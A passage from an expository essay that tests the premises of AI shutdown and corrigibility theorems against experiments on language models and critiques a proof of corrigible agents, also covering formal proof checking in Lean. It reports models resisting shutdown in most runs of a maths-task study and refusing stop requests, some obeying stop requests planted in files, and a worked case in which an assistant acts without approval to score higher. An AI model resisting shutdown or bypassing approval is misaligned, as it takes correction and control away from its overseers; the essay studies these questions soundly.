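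### The cost of neutrality

Thorstad's other criticism is that POST makes agents less useful. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or press a button to extend the game and collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two. A POST agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the averages would be 100 and 50.5. The POST agent would still get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares its coins only with the most it could have collected at the length it chose.

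Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. Either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores that the script in the legal example makes the higher-scoring outcome more likely.

Thornley and colleagues chose their measure because rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer longer games. They also argue that the loss would be smaller in real use than in the grids. A neutral agent still takes any action that improves its work for one possible run length without making it worse for another, and it can prefer to finish tasks early. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from ordinary usefulness, which they plan to measure.

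This defence works best when people decide how long the agent runs, and less well when staying in operation is part of the agent's job. A neutral robot has no reason of its own to spend resources on avoiding a breakdown that would end its run, even if its owners would want it to. Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, which Thornley and Thorstad disagree about.

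### Completeness and Lie algebras

Dropping completeness resembles the move from ordinary to graded Lie algebras that made supersymmetry possible. In both cases the theorem remained valid, but researchers achieved at least part of their goal by allowing a more general mathematical structure. Robert Aumann had published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962, decades before anyone applied the idea to shutdown.

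One difference is that completeness is an explicit axiom, whereas Coleman and Mandula left their assumption about algebra unstated.

A more important difference is that supersymmetry only had to be consistent to show that the old theorem was too narrow, whereas a consistent description of an agent with incomplete preferences is not enough to make anyone safer. Such a description does show that Thornley's second and third theorems do not cover every useful agent, but developers must still be able to train real systems to have these preferences and retain them under pressure. Developers may be able to make the completeness premise false because an AI system's preferences depend partly on how people train it, while physicists could not change the symmetries of nature.

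## Since 2025: trained models compared with the agents the theorems assume

Whether trained AI systems have complete preferences is a question that experiments can help answer, and the same is true of several other premises in alignment theorems. Since 2025 researchers have tested language models in ways that bear on four of them:

| Premise | Where it matters |
|---|---|
| The agent's preferences are complete | Thornley's second theorem |
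| One stable ranking of outcomes lies behind all the agent's choices | Theorems about expected utility maximisers |
| The agent acts to get the outcomes it ranks highest | Turner and colleagues' theorems on power and shutdown |
| Training leaves behaviour in new situations open | Krakovna and Kramar's theorem |

### Complete preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property, and the models could answer only "A" or "B". After asking the questions in both orders, the researchers fitted a utility model in which the value of each outcome follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

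Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, whereas choosing by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time. This is good evidence that the preferences are close to transitive.

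The evidence for completeness is weaker. As a proxy, Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistently a model picked the same option when they varied the question. A model that must answer "A" or "B" also has no way to indicate a preferential gap. If it picks each option half the time, the fitted utilities are equal, which looks like indifference. Someone who could not choose between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album might produce the same data. To distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, researchers would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the choices shift.

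In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing a side. When asked to compare abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, the models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. In concrete dilemmas, Llama models mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models almost never did. Forced choices can therefore make preferences look more complete than they are. But "depends" doesn't necessarily indicate a gap in preferences, because a person with complete preferences over fully described outcomes could also say that the importance of privacy depends on the case.

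Models can also make the opposite mistake. In one test in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), two models received a set of preferences that did not settle which of two bundles was better. They almost never identified when this was the case, although they answered correctly whenever the preferences did settle the matter. A model might similarly give a definite answer about its own preferences when it has none.

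The word "completeness" can also be misleading. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, list completeness among the axioms they test, but they measure it as the probability that a model replies with one of the offered labels, so a model that answered "A" or "B" at random would get a perfect score. Their measure is reasonable for their purposes, but it provides no evidence for Thornley's premise.

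### One stable ranking

Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, and the models reliably rejected clearly worse investments. But moving an investment to another place in the list could change how much a model valued it, and adding a clearly worse third investment could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two.

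Option set independence, one of the conditions of Thornley's first theorem, seems to hold approximately for these choices. Adding the third investment mostly affected the strength of the model's preference, which could change its choice only when it was already close to indifferent.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a harder test. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. For example, the versions might describe better and better treatments for a disease. If a model prefers the fourth treatment to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer the fifth to that outcome. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of cases passed, meaning that the model chose each version at least as often as the one below it. The best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched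 on. When the models compared two versions directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time, so they could identify the order.

This test is strict because a single slip in any of the six steps counts as a failure. If slips were independent, a score of 59.5% would mean the models got each step right about 92% of the time. The result is strong evidence against an exact utility function but much weaker evidence against an approximate one.

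Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models did not reliably score higher. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58.6% and 74.3%. Mazeika and colleagues had found that consistency grows with scale, but developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

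The slips could come from preferential gaps or from plain inconsistency. Thornley and colleagues define a gap as choosing randomly between two options, whereas these models usually chose decisively. But Ajayi and colleagues set the models to always give their most probable answer, which would hide most random choice.

A model's ranking of outcomes can also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task. The overall order stayed much the same, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another also changed, with the highest rate typically about 2.5 times the lowest.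 Such ratios exaggerate small changes when one of the values is close to zero, a problem that does not affect the changes in rank.

Some of these changes involved the preferences that matter for shutdown. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

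These findings count against the premise that a model has one ranking for all situations. A model could still have a fairly stable ranking within a single long task, which may be enough for an argument about shutdown. Small inconsistencies also matter less for Turner and Tadepalli's results, which cover many agents that choose imperfectly. But a developer who measures a model's preferences in one context cannot assume they apply in another.

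### Acting on preferences

A utility function that predicts a model's answers to survey questions may not guide its other behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues used open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, to test whether it does. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the models maximise utility, but these were still direct questions about preferences.

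Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried something closer to motivation. They first measured the preferences of seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices that the researchers had held back. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which was one that the model had ranked either high or low. Other comparisons changed different parts of the prompt. A panel of AI judges compared the results without seeing the prompts:

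| Prompts compared | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort or no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The models could clearly do better or worse work, but offering them something they had ranked highly made no detectable difference. An expected utility maximiser that believed the promise would have tried harder for the better prize. The models may not have believed it, so the experiment does not prove that their preferences never motivate them, but it does show that we cannot infer motivation from a well-fitting utility function. The same caution applies to Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models give lower rankings to outcomes that give an AI coercive power and to changes to their own values.

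*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences from survey-style questions to predict language models' choices in the final round of economic games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs, while other errors varied with the game and the model.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined the premise by studying models' mistakes. They split a model's error over many answers to the same question into bias (making the same mistake every time) and variance (making different ones). A model that always picks the wrong answer C has only bias, while one that switches between A, C and D has a lot of variance. In all the frontier models they tested, variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned for longer or took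 more actions. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

That conclusion goes further than the measurements support. Variance can account for a larger share of error even when a model makes fewer mistakes overall, and combining several attempts reduced the variance. An agent can also make erratic mistakes while pursuing a steady goal, just as a chess player who loses through a different blunder each time is still trying to win. But the study is evidence against the assumption, which Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems require, that an agent carries out long plans optimally.

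### Shutdown and unfinished tasks

Shutdown experiments test the theorems' conclusions more directly than their premises. In a study first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

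When the prompt told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when it was told to comply even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2% when it was told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a similar set-up in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. When they told the models that shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, all three stopped resisting, even when also told that a newer model would replace them. The models also complied every time if the shutdown request came after they had finished the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive.

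That is a convincing explanation of these experiments, but it does not contradict instrumental convergence, because the delivery robot that disables its switch has no drive to survive either. The experiments also show that most of these models gave up the task when the instructions were clear. A model that cares about following instructions may violate Thornley's condition of indifference to attempted button manipulation.

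Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that we can learn much from the maths experiment about situations where carrying on would be catastrophic, since nothing harmful was at stake and one model accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the researchers clarified the instructions. This is a fair limit on the conclusion, although three models resisted in most runs before that clarification.

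Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer models in October 2026. They took records of software work, inserted a request to stop at different points, and recorded how the model responded. In the main experiment, which had 63,000 tests, the model could check whether the request came from a trusted operator. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not comply:

| Model | SWE-bench (fixing software) | Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Real developer sessions | Terminal-Bench, no way to check |
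|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 |

Most models nearly always complied when they could check the request. Doubt about who sent it explains only some of the refusals. In the developer sessions, about 61% of the noncompliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished, though a model's stated reason may not be the real cause.

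High compliance can also be a weakness. When the models had no way to check requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 unauthorised ones hidden in files or data, while Qwen stopped for none. An agent that stops for anyone is not responding to the wishes of the people in charge, so not all of these models had learned the disposition Thorstad hopes for.

The low rates in the table are evidence against the idea that today's models resist shutdown whenever it interferes with a task. But Biyani and colleagues tested only what a model does after a request arrives, and Thornley's first theorem is largely about whether an agent tries to influence the button before anyone presses it. The models also got their goals from prompts, whereas the theorems by Turner and colleagues and by Krakovna and Kramar are usually cited for the worry that a model might have acquired goals of its own in training.

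### What training carries over

Recent experiments don't fit Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with an agent's behaviour in training is equally likely. They also don't fit the almost opposite assumption, made by developers who rely on good test results, that good behaviour will continue in new situations.

Some effects of training do carry over to new scenarios. Mazeika and colleagues used US census data to simulate a citizens' assembly and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The model's political bias also fell in new scenarios. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its investment choices closely matched the target. Their result shows that training can install a preference, but not how widely that preference applies.

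The models trained for POST, however, learned to choose randomly between definite run lengths without becoming neutral about probabilities. Good behaviour in one setting also does not always predict good behaviour in another. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, Qwen failed to comply with 0.9% of shutdown requests on SWE-bench but 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. The two tests used different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.

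Learning the assembly's preferences reduced political bias in new scenarios, so training places some constraint on behaviour in new situations. However, Qwen's compliance on SWE-bench was a limited guide to its compliance on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that good behaviour does not carry over reliably.

Qwen's results fit Krakovna and Kramar's point that good behaviour in one setting is compatible with different behaviour elsewhere. But the citizens' assembly result counts against their assumption that all the compatible goals are equally likely, because training made one kind of behaviour more likely in scenarios outside the training. A realistic version of their theorem would need to give more weight to the goals that a particular training method tends to produce. Researchers have not measured those weights, so we cannot yet use the theorem to estimate how likely a trained model is to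 avoid shutdown.

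## Since 2025: what a computer-checked proof guarantees, and how to test a premise

Experiments can show whether a theorem's premises hold for a real system, and computers can now settle the separate question of whether the conclusion follows from those premises.

### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against the basic rules of logic. Lean, the one most popular with mathematicians, has a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Until recently, people had to translate proofs for these programs by hand. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for which AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

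Formal checking works well when the doubt is about the proof itself. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of a project that the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed in 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct. The contributors finished checking the proof in Lean in 2022.

Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor point out in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Lean cannot check whether the definitions and premises mean what readers think they mean.

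Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is to make a, b and c natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept a one-line refutation, and an AI could then report that it had disproved Fermat's Last Theorem.

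### Formal statements that missed their target

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results. Xena reports that about 290 of them came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

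The written proof and the formal proof can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can blow up. A mismatch like this does not invalidate the formal theorem, but it means Lean has not checked the argument people read. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder in general than the halting problem. Like the undecidability results about AI safety, this result concerns the general case, so an expert can still check a particular translation.

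OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows what people still have to judge after Lean has checked a proof. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts reviewed the proof, and Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one. They found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof, which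 Lean does not check either.

A theorem's name can be misleading too. Washburn (2025), in *New Member*, announced a Lean proof of "Yang–Mills existence and mass gap" with no gaps or added axioms, based on Washburn's own theoretical framework. The theorem's conclusion includes a condition called `is_pure_su3_ym`, and whether the result concerns Yang–Mills theory depends on how Washburn defined it.

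### Are errors moving into the statements?

If computers check the proofs, most remaining errors should be in the statements. OpenAI's collection fits this pattern. Xena reports that OpenAI's authors retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. The known problem in the collection's Lean code was in what the code stated. But nobody has systematically checked all the statements, and Lean itself has had a bug that could let a false proof through.

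Computer-checked theorems are not necessarily becoming less trustworthy, because stronger AI provers can also prove more of the correctly stated ones. Suppose an AI tries to prove 1,000 formal statements, 50 of which are misstated in a way that makes them easier to prove, and it proves half of those 50. If it can prove only 1% of the other 950, about 70% of the statements it proves are misstated. If it can prove half of the 950, the share falls to 5%.

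A successful proof can be evidence that its formal statement is correct. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, which lists every basic building block of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. This reasoning does not rule out a definition so loose that it makes the theorem too easy to prove.

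Lean would have helped with some of the theorems discussed earlier. It would have rejected Krakovna and Kramar's proof until someone added the missing premise about rewards in training, and it would have exposed mistakes like those in Yao's impossibility claims. Coleman and Mandula would have had to write down that their symmetries formed a Lie algebra. But writing down a premise doesn't make anyone doubt it, and Lean would have accepted von Neumann's additivity premise.

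### Six ways to test a premise

The cases so far suggest six tests:

1. Find at least one case that satisfies all the premises at once. If there is none, the theorem is true but says nothing about anything. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, developed a proof about corrigible agents alongside a simulator, which lets readers watch such agents run.
2. Drop each premise in turn and look for a counterexample model, as Bohm's theory was for von Neumann's proof.
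3. Replace exact conditions with approximate ones, as when the human in the off-switch game sometimes makes mistakes.
4. Change the mathematical representation, for example by describing shutdown as many states instead of one.
5. Restate the goal, as physicists did when they settled for imperfect copies of quantum states.
6. Measure the premise in a real system, as Zhou and Ackerman did when they tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer.

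### Nayebi's guarantee for corrigible agents

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* is a good result to test, because it promises a lot and gives its proofs in full. It builds on the partially observable off-switch game, with an assistant that can also send the person messages. The assistant receives five scores, which it multiplies by fixed weights and adds up. The weights below are one choice that meets Nayebi's conditions:

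| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, otherwise down to −1 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every sentence is true, otherwise −1 | 4 |
| Low impact | 0 if a list of chosen quantities stays the same, otherwise down to −1 | 3 |
| Task | Between −1 and +1 | 1 |

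The assistant always waits, because waiting gives it a total of at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, while acting without approval gives it at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

Nayebi's first theorem covers one round. An assistant that maximises the total always waits, preserves access to the switch, tells the truth, gets an impact score of 0, and pursues the task only within those limits. The second theorem allows for errors. If ε_model is the error in the learned scores and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant falls short of the best possible total, the probability of a safety failure is at most

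C × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where C depends on the weights. For the weights above, and an impact score that is always either 0 or −1, C is about 2.3, so a combined error of 0.01 allows failures in at most 2.3% of rounds. The third theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to assistants that create other agents.

### Where the tests find problems

The third theorem requires each safety margin to exceed anything the assistant could gain in later rounds. The margin for the low-impact objective is smaller than its weight, w. Later rounds can be worth up to 2Wγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and W is roughly the sum of the weights. W is more than 4w because three other weights are larger than w. So the premises can all hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means γ must be below 1/9. Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3, which does not account for the fact that raising w also requires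 raising the three larger weights. An assistant with γ below 1/9 values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now.

Capping the rewards, which Nayebi suggests for more patient assistants, can't work once γ reaches 1/2. If every round's reward lies between −M and M, two rewards differ by at most 2M, and later rounds can still be worth at least that much.

The limit on γ matters because without it the assistant can score higher by acting without asking. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the person would respond to the assistant's next proposal by refusing it and shutting the assistant down, but would approve every later proposal. If the assistant asks, it earns 7 points for deference and nothing more, because the formula gives no deference score after shutdown. If it acts without asking, it loses 7 points now but earns 7 in every later round, which is worth about 63 in a long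 game. With the other scores equal, it bypasses the person now so that it can defer to them later. Designers could remove this incentive by continuing to award the deference score after the assistant obeys a shutdown.

The first theorem has a counterexample too. Suppose the impact score tracks whether a parcel is in the depot, and the person approves every delivery. The robot asks, gets approval and delivers the parcel, so its impact score is −1 whatever it says, but by the theorem it should be 0. The proof needs the premise that some truthful message always keeps the impact at zero. Nayebi does not list this premise, and Lean would have caught the omission. Without the premise, the second theorem also fails, because this robot makes no errors but counts as failing every time.

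Lean would not have detected a problem in the definition of switch access. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as all the states that result from an order to switch off, and counts the switch as working if such an order leads to one of them. A dead switch therefore counts as working, and the switch-access score is always 0. Defining shutdown by something independent of the switch, such as the motors having no power, would fix this.

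The theorems show that the assistant will ask the person, but not that it will obey a refusal, because the rules of the game ensure that it stops if the person refuses. In Biyani and colleagues' tests, real models did not always obey.

Even where all the premises hold, the guarantees for many rounds are weak. With γ below 1/9, the bound on failures over ten rounds multiplies the error by more than 387 million. Another bound is meant to limit the gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1, but over 100 rounds it allows a 99.6% chance that the loss exceeds 0.9.

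### What the error bound and the objectives assume

Nayebi's abstract describes the learning error as a mean-squared error, but the theorems need a very different premise, a limit on the largest error over every possible history. If the learned total is wrong by 20 points in one situation out of a million, the mean-squared error is only 0.0004. The mistake hardly matters if that situation arises only by chance, but an assistant that searches for high scores may bring it about.

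The definition of ε_ctrl also assumes too much. It measures the assistant's shortfall against the true objectives, so it assumes that training has already produced an assistant that nearly maximises them. The bound then follows without any premise about learning. A more useful version would measure the shortfall against the learned scores. The argument would then need those scores to have a small average error both in the situations the assistant creates and in those it would create if someone corrected its unsafe choices. This premise is much weaker than a limit on the error in every history, and developers could partly test it by sampling the assistant's behaviour, though they would still have to assume that the tests resemble real use.

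All these errors are differences from the true scores, so someone must know the true scores. Nayebi proposes stand-ins that developers could compute today. For example, deference could be scored by the probability a language model gives to a stop signal, and truthfulness by tests of factual accuracy. The theorems do not cover the gap between a stand-in and the objective it represents.

A perfect truthfulness score would not rule out manipulation either. Among the true messages that keep its impact low, the assistant sends the one it expects to score best on the task. A delivery robot could say that a route is short without mentioning that the bridge is weak. If its task score is right, the robot has no reason to mislead anyone, but people need corrigibility most when the task score is wrong. Nayebi recognises that a truthful message can omit crucial information and relies on the low-impact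 objective to prevent harm, so designers must put the right quantities on that objective's list. Specifying five objectives is probably still easier than specifying all human values.

### Why imperfect theorems can still help

Nayebi's basic idea survives these objections. In a single round, an agent that gives waiting enough weight will wait, and the repaired bound on how often it fails to wait is proportional to its errors. Such a result can be useful even if its premises are not exactly true.

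Engineers design bridges with Newton's mechanics, which is false but very accurate for that purpose. Similarly, a proof that some software accepts correction in a Newtonian world would be good evidence that it also does so in ours, unless its behavior depends on the difference. If a theorem shows that premises X imply a system is safe, the system is at least as likely to be safe as X is to be true. The theorem therefore helps whenever we have better evidence for X than we had for safety.

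A theorem's conclusion can fail even when its premise is nearly true, as the fragility of exact indifference to shutdown shows. A proof about training in infinitely small steps might predict the wrong outcome for real training, because real steps are finite and can carry a network past a turning point. An AI system that searches for high scores may also find the situations in which a premise is false, a risk that engineers don't face when they use Newton's mechanics to design a bridge.

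That is a reason to publish a theorem's limits along with its conclusion. Holtman proved that a safety layer keeps an agent corrigible in a large set of "non-hostile universes", and warned that forces in a hostile universe could break the layer. Anyone using the design would know to protect the layer from attack and to ask what the agent would do if that protection failed.
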